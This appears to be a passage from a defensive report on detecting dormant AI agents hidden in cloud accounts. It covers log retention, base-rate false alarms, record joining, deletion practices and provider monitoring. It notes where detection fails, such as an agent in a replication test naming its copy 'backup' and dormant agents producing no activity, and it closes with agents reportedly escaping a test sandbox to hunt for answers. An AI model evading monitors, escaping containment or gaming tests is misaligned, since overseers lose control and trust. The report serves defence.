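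The new memorandum should help in another respect, because its minimum list includes logs that identify which items somebody accessed, modified or destroyed. On AWS, collecting these logs generally means turning on data events for the systems concerned. The list does not mention billing data. Agencies also have to track what share of their hardware and software appears in a central inventory, rising from 70% at the first level of maturity to 95% at the fourth.

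CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, published detailed logging guidance on 20 August, according to *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026). Agencies must submit a logging plan within 90 days, by 18 November, and reach the third maturity level, "Advanced", within 320 days, by 6 July 2027. Barmettler, whose company sells assessments of agencies' readiness, points out that the Advanced level requires only three months of searchable logs while the memorandum's baseline requires six, so an agency could meet its maturity target and still break the rule.

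Barmettler also reports that the guidance covers AI systems, for which agencies should log prompts, model outputs, and agents' decisions and actions. These logs would help an investigator reconstruct what an approved agent did before it became dormant. But an unapproved agent would not be connected to that logging, and a dormant agent has no prompts or outputs to record.

The rules bind only federal agencies and don't cover those agencies' national security systems. CISA encourages other organizations to use the guidance as a benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*. A company worried about agents that stay dormant for a long time should treat the one-year figure as a minimum.

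### Microsoft's change after the 2023 intrusion

Defaults have also changed in response to an attack. In 2023 intruders got into US government email hosted by Microsoft. According to CISA, a federal agency spotted them in its Microsoft 365 audit logs and reported the activity. The agency used a log that Microsoft did not then provide to every customer, so an agency with a cheaper licence might have had no such log to check.

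Microsoft agreed to make the expanded logs available to all federal agencies using its audit service, whatever their licence, and turned them on automatically. It also raised the default retention period for customers of the standard version from 90 to 180 days, for records created on or after 17 October 2023, according to Microsoft's *Audit (Premium)*. The 180-day default is still in effect. For the premium version, Microsoft's *Audit log retention policies* gives one year for records from Entra and the main email and file services and 180 days for most others, with up to ten years available under a custom policy. The ten-year option needs an additional licence.

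These periods apply to Microsoft 365's audit log, which is separate from Azure's activity log and Entra's logs. Azure's record of a function's creation still expires after 90 days. However, a company with the premium version of the Microsoft 365 log can find Entra audit records there for up to a year, after Entra has deleted its own copies. If the installer created a new identity for the agent, the audit record may still show on day 120 which account was responsible, but not on day 425.

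### The case against keeping everything

In arguing for shorter retention, Vought says M-21-31 made agencies store vast amounts of data "without clear utility", and that this was neither practical nor worth the money for most of them. His argument has some merit. Google Cloud leaves most Data Access logs off by default because they can be very large. According to Help Net Security, CISA's guidance warns that sending everything to one analysis platform becomes expensive and fragile as the volume grows, and that even a fully connected log can be useless if entries arrive late or lack key details. An agency that spends its budget on storage may be unable to pay anyone to review the logs.

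Privacy is the other objection to keeping logs for years. Audit logs contain names, email addresses, network addresses and the times at which people worked, so several years of them form a detailed record of employees' behaviour. An intruder who obtained it would learn a great deal about how the company operates. European data protection law also requires organizations to keep personal data no longer than its purpose requires. Google Cloud already limits what it records in some cases. For example, it sometimes redacts a person's email address when it refuses a read request.

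Both objections are strong against keeping every log for years, but much weaker against keeping the entries that would identify who installed a dormant agent. The installation in the running example produced about seven management events. A company could keep entries for new resources, identities, schedules and permissions for a long time, and let records of individual file reads expire after a few months. The set of entries kept longer would be small, and most of the people named in it would be administrators and developers. The company has good reason to be able to trace their changes to its systems.

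It is harder to decide how long the period should be, because nobody has published data on how long dormant agents last. Vought's memorandum warns of attackers who use AI to stay in a system undetected "over a substantial period of time", yet it cuts the required period from 30 months to 12. Without that data, neither figure is based on evidence about dormant agents, and an agent can outlast any fixed period if nobody looks for it. A company can avoid guessing by keeping a resource's creation entry for as long as the resource exists and for perhaps a year after its deletion.

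## Telling a dormant agent from forgotten resources

Even with complete records, a company still has to distinguish a dormant agent from the other unused resources in its accounts. Most of these are harmless, and no single sign reliably separates them from an agent. Administrators can learn more by joining the records to see which resources belong together. They can also make an unexplained group safe by disabling it before they know what it is.

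### Five kinds of inactivity

People often use words such as "idle", "orphaned" and "dormant" interchangeably, although they mean different things:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Available for use but doing little or no work | A virtual machine that is switched on but has had no visitors for a month |
| Standby | Inactive on purpose, ready for a known event | A spare copy of a payment system |
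| Abandoned | Its users have stopped using it but have not removed it | A test database from a finished project |
| Orphaned | No known owner or working system needs it | A bucket whose creator left years ago and that no program reads |
| Dormant | An agent that runs no model but keeps the means to restart | The agent in the running example |

A resource can fit several of these descriptions at once. An agent that a team built, stopped using and left enabled is both abandoned and dormant, and it may become orphaned when the team's last member leaves. Only "dormant" concerns what the agent could do next, and none of the terms indicates whether anybody meant harm.

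Software vendors define some of the terms more narrowly. nOps, which sells cost-management software, calls a Google Cloud resource orphaned if it has become detached from its parent workload, and idle if it is attached and running but unused. By that definition, nothing in the running example is orphaned, because its parts are all attached to one another. Red Hat's *Optimizing cloud resource management* describes a tool that calls a machine idle if it has used less than 2% of its processor and almost no network capacity for seven days. This test cannot flag an agent that has no machine.

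### Four hard cases

A function that compiles a sales report on the first day of each quarter can go 92 days between runs, so a rule that flags anything unused for 90 days will sometimes flag it just before it is due. Between runs, the function is a dormant agent if it calls a model to investigate the figures and decide who should see them, but not if it only adds them up. Even if it is a dormant agent, it is harmless and somebody needs it. A review should therefore look back further than the company's longest regular cycle. AWS's 400-day record of role activity is just long enough for a job that runs once a year.

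A disaster-recovery copy is a duplicate of a working system that a company keeps in case the original fails. It may have stored data, code, triggers and an identity that can rent many machines at short notice, so it can look a lot like the dormant agent in the running example. A name containing "backup" is weak evidence that something is a recovery copy, since one agent in Liu and colleagues' replication test added that word to the name of its own copy. Stronger evidence is that the copy matches a live system, changes when that system changes, and appears in the logs during recovery exercises. The weights in the running example have not changed in 14 months, and a recovery copy that old would be of little use for most systems.

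A research team's archived weights could have the same storage charges as a dormant agent's, but nothing is set to start them. To tell the two apart, the administrator has to find out whether anything with a trigger can read the bucket. Many companies have roles that can read every bucket in the account, so access through such a role is weak evidence of a dormant agent. A role that can read only that bucket and is attached to a scheduled function is much stronger evidence.

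The hardest case is a dormant, orphaned agent that an employee built for the company before leaving. Its inventory and bill could be identical to those in the running example. The evidence that distinguishes the two is mostly within the company, such as a work ticket, a code repository or a colleague who remembers the project. The company should stop the agent from restarting whether or not it finds this evidence, because the agent still has working credentials and nobody is supervising it. The agent's origin matters when deciding whether to search the rest of the account for an intruder.

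### How common inactivity is

Forgotten agents seem to be very common in companies. According to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents over 12 weeks and found that about 76% of enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and about 44% had not run in 180 days. Outsiders could still start roughly a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsigned webhook, a web address that accepts requests without verifying who sent them. Of all the agents, 19% had non-expiring keys or tokens in their settings.

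Arrakis sells security products and drew the sample from its customers, who may not be typical. Regular schedules also explain some of the inactivity. An agent that runs once a quarter would count as inactive for about one month in every three under the 60-day test, but it would never count as inactive under the 180-day test. The 44% must therefore be agents that run very rarely or that nobody uses. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, thinks companies leave such agents in place because "nobody owns it". The figures cover only agents on systems that Arrakis could already see and don't show how many agents an intruder had installed.

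Estimates of how many other cloud resources are inactive vary widely with the method. Yang, Arora and colleagues studied thousands of virtual machines at a company (*Optimizing IT FinOps and Sustainability through Unsupervised Workload Characterization*, 2024). Their algorithm sorted periods of each machine's activity into four groups by processor, memory, network and disk use, and they treated the quietest group as inactive. They classed 35.6% of the machines as non-productive because they had been inactive for the previous seven days. Standard fixed-threshold rules found only 1.1%.

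The IBM researchers had no list of which machines were actually unused, so they could not check either figure directly. They considered 35.6% reasonable because earlier work had put the share at over 30%. *iCSI* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2017) and *Identifying Resources for Cloud Garbage Collection* (Shen, Young and colleagues) also give figures of about a third, but both take them from earlier studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent measurements would be. A seven-day window is also short, so a machine that works only on the first of each month would look non-productive for most of the month.

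Measurements of activity can mislead in both directions. *iCSI* notes that virus scans and software updates can make an unused machine look busy, while a machine on which someone is editing text can look almost idle. Microsoft's *Moving from a 'Scream Test' to holistic lifecycle management* describes a more direct method, which the company used nearly a decade ago, before moving its systems to the cloud. Engineers turned off servers that seemed inactive and waited for complaints. About 15% of all Microsoft's machines turned out to be unused.

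Old keys are common too. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), based on thousands of the monitoring company's customers, found that 30% of AWS users with active keys had one more than three years old. The figure was 29% for Google Cloud service accounts and about 13% for applications in Microsoft's Entra ID. A three-year-old key may still be in daily use, but the 2024 edition also measured disuse. It found that 60% of AWS users had an active key more than a year old, and over half of those users had credentials unused for more than 90 days.

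These figures mostly cover machines and keys, whereas the agent in the running example depends on a function, a schedule and a role. NHIMG's *Cloud security in 2025* cites a finding that 78% of organizations have roles unused for more than 90 days, but that figure counts an organization with one such role the same as one with thousands. Still, the evidence is enough to conclude that a search for inactive resources will return many harmless ones.

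### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare enough. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) calculated this effect for software that searches audit logs for intrusions. He imagined a small network with a million log entries a day, of which 20 came from two intrusions. If the software caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one harmless entry in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would still be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 98% would be false. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring alarms long before that point.

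The same calculation works for dormant agents. The numbers here are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a large company has 200,000 inactive resources, and one of them is a dormant agent's footprint, treated as a single resource to keep the sums simple. A rule has a 95% chance of flagging the footprint and a 1% chance of flagging each harmless resource. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a flagged resource is the footprint is

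P(footprint | flag) = P(footprint) × P(flag | footprint) ÷ P(flag)

In this case:

- Expected real alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- Expected false alarms: 199,999 × 0.01 ≈ 2,000
- Chance that a given alarm is real: 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 2,000) ≈ 0.05%, or about 1 in 2,100

Improving the 95% detection rate would hardly help, because a rule that never missed a footprint would still produce 2,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the rule could flag only about one harmless resource in 210,000.

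#### Adding a second sign

The company could add a second rule of equal quality and investigate only resources that both rules flag. If the rules are independent, meaning that when one flags a harmless resource the other is no more likely to flag it too, the false alarms fall to 199,999 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 20. This seems worthwhile even though the chance of catching the footprint also falls, from 95% to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

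The obvious signs are not independent, because neglect causes most of them. When a project ends and its team moves to other work, nobody reads its bucket, changes its keys, uses its permissions or updates its owner tags. A resource that fails one of these tests is therefore much more likely than average to fail the others. If 30% of the harmless resources that the first rule flags also fail the second, the company gets 600 false alarms instead of 20.

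The table compares the three situations, assuming the rules are independent when applied to a real footprint. The last column uses VMware's figure for one customer, which spent about three hours per inactive machine finding it, notifying people and following up before reclaiming it. Because the figure comes from a single customer and covers machines rather than agents, it gives only a rough idea of the workload.

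| Rules | False alarms | Chance of catching the footprint | Chance that an alarm is real | Staff time at 3 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 2,000 | 95% | 1 in 2,100 | 6,000 hours |
| Two independent rules | 20 | 90% | 1 in 23 | 60 hours |
| Two rules with 30% overlap | 600 | 90% | 1 in 670 | 1,800 hours |

A second sign helps most if neglect does not explain it. When a project has an unread bucket, a scheduled function that can rent GPU machines is stronger evidence of a dormant agent than a missing owner tag, because neglect can explain the missing tag but projects don't acquire schedules or permissions by being forgotten. The bucket and the function may still be related, since a machine-learning team could leave both behind, but most forgotten projects would have only the bucket.

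Administrators can also reduce false alarms by examining groups of linked resources instead of single ones. If the 200,000 resources formed 20,000 groups, a rule with the same 1% error rate would produce about 200 false alarms. Axelsson made a similar adjustment when he counted the ten log entries from an average intrusion as one event.

Searching for a dormant agent is easier than Axelsson's problem in one respect, because an inactive resource needs a full investigation only once, whereas his imagined network produced a million new log entries every day. After that investigation, the company can record who needs the resource and look again only if its settings change or its owner leaves. Erbacher et al. (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argue that security teams should analyse false alarms as carefully as real ones. A company with 600 false alarms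 could record why each resource was harmless and use those notes to decide which kinds the rule should leave out next time.

### Joining the records

An administrator can avoid much of this work by starting with functions that have triggers. These are a good place to look for agents like the one in the running example, with or without stored weights. A full search would repeat the process for other resources that can start by themselves, such as virtual machines with timers.

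The administrator takes one function from the inventory and looks it up in the other records, matching them by its identifier, account and region. In the running example, this is what they would find:

| Record | What to look up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The function, its role and its schedule | A monthly schedule starts the function, and its role can read one bucket and rent GPU machines |
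| Audit log | Who created the function, and what else that identity created around the same time | The same key created the bucket, role and schedule within minutes |
| Detailed bill | Usage by the function and the bucket | The function ran on 14 days, a month apart, and the bucket has held the same terabyte since day 0 |
| Last-used data | What the role has done | It may have made small monthly requests, but it has never rented a machine |

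If the audit log's creation entries have expired, the administrator can't use them to identify the installer but can continue the search with dates from the bill and the inventory.

The next step is to check whether the storage, credential and trigger belong together, which they do here. A team that retrains a model every month could have the same arrangement, but its bill would include GPU charges each month, and the model's weights would probably change.

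Administrators also need to know whether anything outside the group depends on it. Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023) describes SCARF, a system that looks for such dependencies when finding unused types of data, such as database tables, across the company. It combines information about the data with counts of reads in production and a search for code that refers to the data. SCARF ignores reads by backup software, which is also sensible when checking when a bucket was last used. But it will not automatically delete data if any code refers to it, even code that nobody runs.

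In the running example, that rule would protect the agent's weights because the function's code refers to them. Meta partly solves this problem by having another part of SCARF remove dead code first, but the agent's function runs every month, so it would not count as dead.

The administrator can avoid this by listing the systems the company knows it needs, following their connections to everything they depend on, and examining whatever is left, which would include the agent's whole group. *Garbo*, a small open-source tool by the developer natict, does this for AWS. Users declare their "core resources", and the tool reports the resources it classifies as unused without deleting anything. Its developer calls it "a very early version". The method depends on a complete list, so if a company forgot to declare its disaster-recovery copy, that would appear in the results too.

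Finally, the administrator has to ask whether anyone claims the group. Anyone who does should be able to explain what the function does, why it needs permission to rent GPU machines and when it last did something useful. If the person named in the creation entry has never heard of the function, their key may have been stolen, and the matter becomes a security investigation. If that person has left the company, the administrator can ask their old team and set a deadline for a reply.

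### Removing everything that nobody claims

A company could skip most of this classification and remove every resource that nobody claims. This would remove a dormant agent even if nobody recognized it. The base-rate problem would also matter much less, because most of the false alarms would be resources the company didn't need. But the company would also remove the few that somebody did need.

Microsoft's engineers used a "Scream Test", turning servers off and waiting for complaints, partly because they often didn't know who owned a server. The company now reviews its resources about every six months. In one trial, a Microsoft finance team removed 233 resources and saved more than $15,000 a month, or about $64 each on average. In the running example, the agent's terabyte costs at most $23 a month, so a clean-up that starts with the largest savings might not reach it.

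Meta has automated the process with a system called SCARF. When SCARF finds an unused type of data, it notifies the responsible team, waits, and then blocks all reads and writes for a further period before deleting anything. It does not need a reply to proceed. In one year it removed 12.8 million types of data from 21 systems. Meta reports that engineers rarely find real usage that SCARF missed, but it gives no error rate. According to *Dead Code Removal at Meta*, a conference paper about SCARF, the system requests input from developers where it cannot act automatically.

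Even when everyone agrees that something is obsolete, an attempt to delete it can remove things still in use. In April 2022, the software company Atlassian wanted to delete an old app from its customers' sites. According to Atlassian (2022), the team requesting the deletion supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of the app's. A test on 30 sites had worked because it used the correct identifiers. The next run deleted 883 sites, belonging to 775 customers, in 23 minutes. Some customers waited up to 14 days to get their sites back, although backups limited data loss to five minutes' worth.

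A customer reported the problem eight minutes after the script started, so blocking the sites for a short period before deleting them would probably have prevented most of the damage. TechRadar's *Atlassian reveals more on huge outage* reports that the script had a recoverable "mark for deletion" mode as well as a permanent one. Atlassian then committed to making deletions recoverable in all its systems, and later reported that fewer of its services can now delete things. The incident also deleted some customers' contact details, which stopped them from requesting help in the usual way, so a company that relies on complaints has to make sure that a deletion doesn't prevent people from making them.

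Disabling a resource before deleting it is therefore safer, but the waiting period needs to be long. Red Hat's *What is your Linux server hardware decommissioning process?* describes a 30-day process with notices, a scream test and a final shutdown. A quarterly report has only about a one-in-three chance of coming due in that time. Nobody would miss a disaster-recovery copy until there was a disaster, so the company should exempt standby systems that have a named owner and a recent successful test.

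Waiting a long time before deleting a dormant agent costs very little. Once the company has disabled the schedule, blocked the role and deactivated any keys, the agent is switched off, even if its files remain. Disabling all three matters because the agent may have another trigger that nobody has found. Keeping a terabyte of weights for another 13 months, long enough for any annual job to come due, costs about $300 in standard storage and much less in an archive. Immediate deletion would save that money but could destroy the only copy of something the company needs.

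The scream test still cannot distinguish an intruder's agent from an old experiment, because nobody is likely to complain about losing either. A company that deletes both without inspecting them could remove an agent and never learn that somebody had broken in. During the waiting period, it can run the joined search on every unclaimed group that has both a trigger and permission to rent machines or call a model, and save the code and log entries before deleting anything.

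## What the provider can see that the customer cannot

A company that finds an unexplained function can search only its own accounts. If the same installer has left the same function in twenty other companies' accounts, none of them can see the pattern. The cloud provider could, because it has records on all its customers. However, there seems to be no public account of a provider using those records to find dormant agents, and contracts, encryption and privacy law limit which records it could examine.

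A customer has the audit logs, bills and inventories for its own resources, and can inspect what its stored files contain and what its running programs do. The provider stores this content but normally doesn't look at it. The provider also has operational records that cover every customer, including payment details and the addresses people sign in from.

### What providers collect

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines whether cloud providers could help governments enforce rules on AI. It draws on the privacy policies of six providers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and on six interviews with providers. It sorts the data that providers can see into five categories, which the table applies to the running example.

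| Category | Examples | Do providers collect it? | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Names, payment cards, IP addresses, device identifiers | Yes | The company's details, and probably the address the installer used |
| Technical data for billing | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | A terabyte of storage, 14 short function runs and no GPU hours |
| Data about groups of machines | Power use, network traffic between machines | Yes | Almost nothing until the restart |
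| Data about single machines | How busy each AI chip and its memory are | Some do | Almost nothing until the restart |
| Customers' code and data | Programs, files, training settings | No | The function's code and the weights |

Providers use the first four categories to send bills, maintain their systems, market new services, and detect fraud and abuse. They could also use the technical data to infer roughly what kind of large AI job a customer is running and how much computing it has used. Heim and colleagues consider the billing data very hard or impossible for a customer to alter. An intruder with full control of a company's account could therefore delete the company's copies of its logs but not the provider's measurements.

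According to Heim and colleagues, providers keep these records for as long as regulations or their own business purposes require, and the period varies with the sensitivity of the data. An investigator therefore cannot rely on a fixed retention period. The policies in the study date from 2022 to 2024 and providers revise them, so a company should check the current privacy notice and its own contract.

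Payment records probably last longest, because tax and accounting laws usually require businesses to keep them for years. But in the running example, they identify only the company that has been paying for the storage. The installer's address would be more useful. By day 425 it has expired from the customer's default logs, but the provider may still have it. A company that finds an agent should quickly ask the provider to preserve any sign-in records it has, even if the provider will release them only to the police.

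### Content that providers do not inspect

Heim and colleagues report that providers will not access customers' data without permission unless they need to do so to keep their systems working or to comply with the law. Providers also typically audit their employees' access to customer data.

Encryption can turn this commitment into a technical limit. If the provider manages the encryption keys, it could in principle read the agent's weights. If the customer keeps the keys outside the provider's systems, the provider can't read the data, although it still knows how much there is and when it arrived. In either case, the provider can't tell from the size of the agent's bucket that it contains model weights.

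Confidential computing extends this protection to running programs by hiding a customer's code and data from the provider in a sealed part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment. Heim and colleagues hope that customers will eventually use it to prove particular facts about their work, such as which data they trained a model on, without revealing anything else. This could work well for an AI company that wants to show it is following the rules, but it does not help with a dormant agent that nobody knows about, because no customer would think to offer a proof.

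### Why methods for finding training runs miss stored weights

Most research on what providers could detect concerns the training of very large models. The provider starts by estimating how much computing a customer could have done:

operations = number of AI chips × peak operations per second for each chip × seconds of use × average share of the peak achieved

A dormant agent has no AI chips, so the result is zero whether it stores one terabyte or a hundred.

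The provider would hardly notice the restart either, because the agent would use so little computing power. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a training run. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching it would take about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 days, or 5.4 million chip-days. The 122-billion-parameter model in the Palisade experiments needs about two such chips, which would take about 7,400 years to reach the threshold.

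Providers could also train software to recognize AI work from power use, network traffic and chip activity. In one test on a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, such software was 95% accurate at distinguishing ten types of AI model. But researchers in this field have mostly used jobs they ran themselves, under more uniform conditions than those in a commercial data centre. Heim and colleagues also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that nobody has systematically tested these methods on customers who disguise their work. Better testing would make the methods more useful for identifying large training runs, but they would still need some activity to classify.

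Methods that look for running models have the same gap. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about detecting AI systems outside human control. A cybersecurity director among them called monitoring traffic to the companies that run AI models "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". An agent that relies on a leading hosted model produces such traffic whenever it reasons, but not while it is dormant.

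After a restart, a provider would still have to distinguish the agent from ordinary customers. Bollinger and colleagues found that a rogue agent's computing is hard to tell apart from legitimate automated activity. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that misuse may not always need enough computing to stand out to a cloud provider.

### Signals across many accounts

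The provider's main advantage in looking for a dormant agent is that it can compare accounts, and it could start with payment details and sign-up patterns. According to Heim and colleagues, providers collect card numbers, IP addresses, device identifiers, and the time zone and language of a user's device. They already use their records to detect fraud and exchange information with other companies for the same purpose. If somebody opened thirty accounts with one card and stored the same amount of data in each, a fraud team could link the accounts. Heim and colleagues do not report that any provider uses this information to look for AI agents.

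In the running example, the company pays for the storage with its own card, so the provider could instead check whether the installer's address also appears in the accounts of unrelated customers. A shared address is weak evidence, though, because it may belong to a common service, as the Telegram address did in the Datadog case.

A provider could also compare the hashes of stored files with those of published open-weight models, which anyone can calculate. Heim and colleagues mention a legal precedent for searching content, since some laws require providers to detect and report child sexual abuse material. There seems to be no documented case of a provider searching for model weights this way, and a match would mean little because many customers store the same popular models for ordinary reasons. The method also works only on exact copies that the provider can read.

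The agent's function code would be better to compare. Finding the same few kilobytes of code in the accounts of unrelated companies would be unusual, unless it came from a common software package. AWS already calculates a hash of each function's code and shows it to the customer. A company that finds a suspicious function can search its other accounts for that hash, then send the hash to AWS. Searching for one known hash intrudes far less than scanning every customer's files and produces far fewer false alarms.

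Finally, a provider could list accounts whose owners pay every month although nobody signs in and no program makes a request. An agent waiting in its own account for an outside message would match this description, but so would many archives. The closest documented practice is Google Cloud's search for unattended projects, which sends its results to customers to help them clean up. Providers also have little commercial reason to question a customer who pays on time. The agent in the running example would not appear on such a list, because its company uses the account every day.

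If the agent uses a hosted model, the model company also has records. It knows when somebody last used the agent's key, and it may have the text of past requests, which a cloud provider would not normally see. Model companies do act on this kind of information. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using the company's Claude Code agent to attack about thirty organizations (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026).

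That group was active, but a key that has made no requests for 14 months gives the model company nothing to analyse. The company could still ask the owner whether they need the key, or make unused keys expire after a set time. Expiry would stop an agent that depends on the key from restarting, even if nobody had found the agent.

### Customer identification rules

Banks must identify their customers before opening an account, a practice called "know your customer" (KYC). Several researchers want cloud providers to do the same. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that providers verify every customer who uses more than a set level of computing, link usage logs to verified identities and refuse unverified customers access above that level. Regulators would inspect the records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes checks that would also cover a customer's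 ultimate owners, key staff and stated purpose.

A dormant agent uses almost no computing, so it would fall below any threshold meant for large AI developers. The US Commerce Department has proposed a rule that would reach smaller accounts. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, which its Bureau of Industry and Security published as a draft on 29 January 2024, concerns infrastructure as a service, the renting out of basic computing resources such as machines and storage. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the rule would require US providers and their foreign resellers to verify their foreign customers' identities, keep records, and report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

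The department had not settled the details of record-keeping. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, the department asked for comments on the record-keeping requirements and on minimum standards for verification, among other points. For dormant agents, the most important detail is when the retention period begins. If it began when the customer opened the account, the identity record could expire while the agent was still dormant. Starting the period when the account closed would avoid this.

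The comment period ended on 29 April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), an industry group, was among the respondents. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy collected in March 2025.

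The draft rule's status in 2026 is unclear. The draft implemented two executive orders, and President Trump revoked one of them, Biden's order on AI, in January 2025. The proposed identity checks do not depend on that order, because the other one, a 2021 order on malicious cyber activity, directed the department to propose them. Until the department issues a final rule, the draft does not require providers to check or record anything.

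Even a final rule would do little in the running example, because the provider would have verified the company that owns the account and the installer would not have had to identify themselves. Identity checks are more useful against an agent with its own account, because someone would have to vouch for it or deceive the provider. Heim and colleagues warn that AI is making convincing fake documents easier to produce. They suggest borrowing the deeper checks that banks use for high-risk customers, but providers could hardly afford those for every account that stores a terabyte.

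Critics of the Commerce proposal object to its breadth. Heim and colleagues cite a US advisory committee on telecommunications, which argued that verifying all foreign customers would not stop cyber threats, would harm privacy and would make American providers less competitive. The plan Heim and colleagues propose avoids much of this criticism by covering only the few customers who train the most powerful models, but this also excludes nearly every account that might contain a dormant agent.

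### Proposals for dealing with rogue AI

More recent work focuses on information sharing between companies. Mittelsteadt and colleagues, most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that attackers who use AI agents already spread their work over several models and platforms, so no single company sees enough to recognize an attack. They propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, in which model companies, cloud platforms and other firms would pool what they know about hostile agents and coordinate their responses. They also want a standard format for alerts, so that one company can quickly use another's warning.

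The exchange did not exist when they published in May 2026, and they recommended drawing up plans for it. As they describe it, the exchange would mainly handle signs of attacks in progress, which a dormant agent doesn't produce. It could still help after somebody finds one. The company in the running example could submit the function's hash and any surviving record of the installer's address, and other members could search for both, which might expose dormant copies they had not otherwise detected.

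Bollinger and colleagues want infrastructure providers to share data with independent monitors as well. They list twelve kinds of trace that a rogue AI might leave, including unexpected replication across cloud infrastructure. They consider this trace highly valuable as evidence, and rate the chance of observing it as low for outsiders but high for someone with a regulator's access. These ratings are informed judgements, and they note that nobody has tested their framework on a real case of an AI escaping control because there are no confirmed cases.

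### Objections to provider scanning

Privacy is the most immediate objection. European law restricts companies' use of personal data for purposes other than the one they collected it for, so a provider can't assume it may search billing records for AI agents. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* cites an argument that identity checks by cloud providers would conflict with privacy rules. Customers outside the United States have a further concern, since a provider's government can also gain access to its records. As Heim and colleagues note, the EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending Europeans' data to the United States.

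Heim and colleagues reply that providers can learn a lot from data they already have without opening any files, and that they could limit reporting to customers they have reasonable grounds to suspect. This is a good answer for large training runs, which are visible in hardware and power use. It is less convincing for a dormant agent, because its metadata looks like that of an archive and the provider would have to open the files to learn more.

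It may be better for providers to ask for consent. They already access customer data when the customer permits it, so they could offer optional scans for unused functions and stored weights. A company worried about agents in its own account would have good reason to accept, but if the account belongs to the agent or its operator, they could decline.

AI companies have a different worry, that a competitor could learn what they are working on if a scanner identified their unpublished weights. A model's weights may be the most valuable thing they own, and some large cloud providers develop competing models or have close financial ties to a developer, as Microsoft does with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. The risk is much smaller if the provider searches only for the hashes of published models and of functions that somebody has already reported.

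Customers might also move to providers that watch less closely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that a customer refused by one provider can divide its work among others. For large training runs, Heim and colleagues argue convincingly that few providers have enough chips and that dividing the work among more than ten of them would be very difficult. That argument doesn't apply to storage, because almost any provider can store a terabyte. International standards would narrow the differences between providers, but agreeing on them would take years. Customers moving away is less of a concern when the agent is in an ordinary company's account, because the company has no reason to leave a provider that warns it about intruders.

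False suspensions could do more damage than the agents. If a provider with a million customers suspended every account flagged by a test that wrongly flags one customer in a thousand, it would shut down 1,000 innocent customers, perhaps including a hospital or a payroll service. Heim and colleagues suggest milder steps, such as asking the customer for an explanation or limiting a single workload, and they want customers to be able to appeal. These steps suit a dormant agent particularly well because it does nothing while the provider waits for a reply. Once an agent has restarted, the provider has a stronger case for acting before it asks the customer.

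### Who can act on a finding

The customer is usually in the best position to act on a dormant agent, because it can switch the agent off without affecting anything else and can find out whether anyone needs it. But the provider may need to tell the customer that there is a dormant agent to look for.

The provider can suspend a whole account at any time, which Heim and colleagues describe as highly feasible and already common. Shutting down a particular AI model is harder, because the provider would have to see the customer's code or data to identify it. For a stored function, the provider could send the customer its name and region and let them decide. If the agent relies on a hosted model, the model company can cancel the agent's key without affecting the rest of the customer's cloud account.

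Authorities can compel a provider to disclose confidential records or content. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American investigators obtain data from US providers even when it is stored abroad. Their power to order a shutdown is narrower. The Commerce draft would let the government make providers restrict accounts, but only when the foreign customer or country involved has a demonstrated pattern of malicious cyber activity. It would not cover a dormant agent in an American company's account, or an agent in a foreign account that had not yet done anything.

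In most cases, then, the provider would have to reach the customer, and the customer would have to respond. That is least likely to work for a forgotten account, where the contact address may belong to somebody who left years ago. Before any provider starts looking for dormant agents, a company can fix this by giving every account a shared security address that several current employees read.

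## Must a dormant agent leave a record that someone can find?

If neither the customer nor the provider has found a dormant agent, perhaps nobody looked, or perhaps there was nothing to find. The argument that there is always something to find has four premises:

1. An agent that can restart must keep something somewhere.
2. In a cloud, what it keeps is a resource in some account.
3. Every such resource appears in at least one log, bill or inventory.
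4. Somebody holds that record and has reason to read it.

Together, these four imply that someone can find every dormant agent in a cloud. The running example fits all four, because the company's own inventory lists the function, schedule, role and bucket. Several incidents in 2026 are harder tests, because the agents used other people's computers, accounts and websites. All of those agents were active, so the incidents don't show how long a dormant one would go unnoticed. They do show where agents leave things and whether the people in charge of those places recognised what was there.

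### The records of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company that runs the public model repository. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they were OpenAI's agents, taking an internal test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. They escaped the isolated test environment through flaws in an internal server that supplied them with software packages, then searched Hugging Face for the test's answers.

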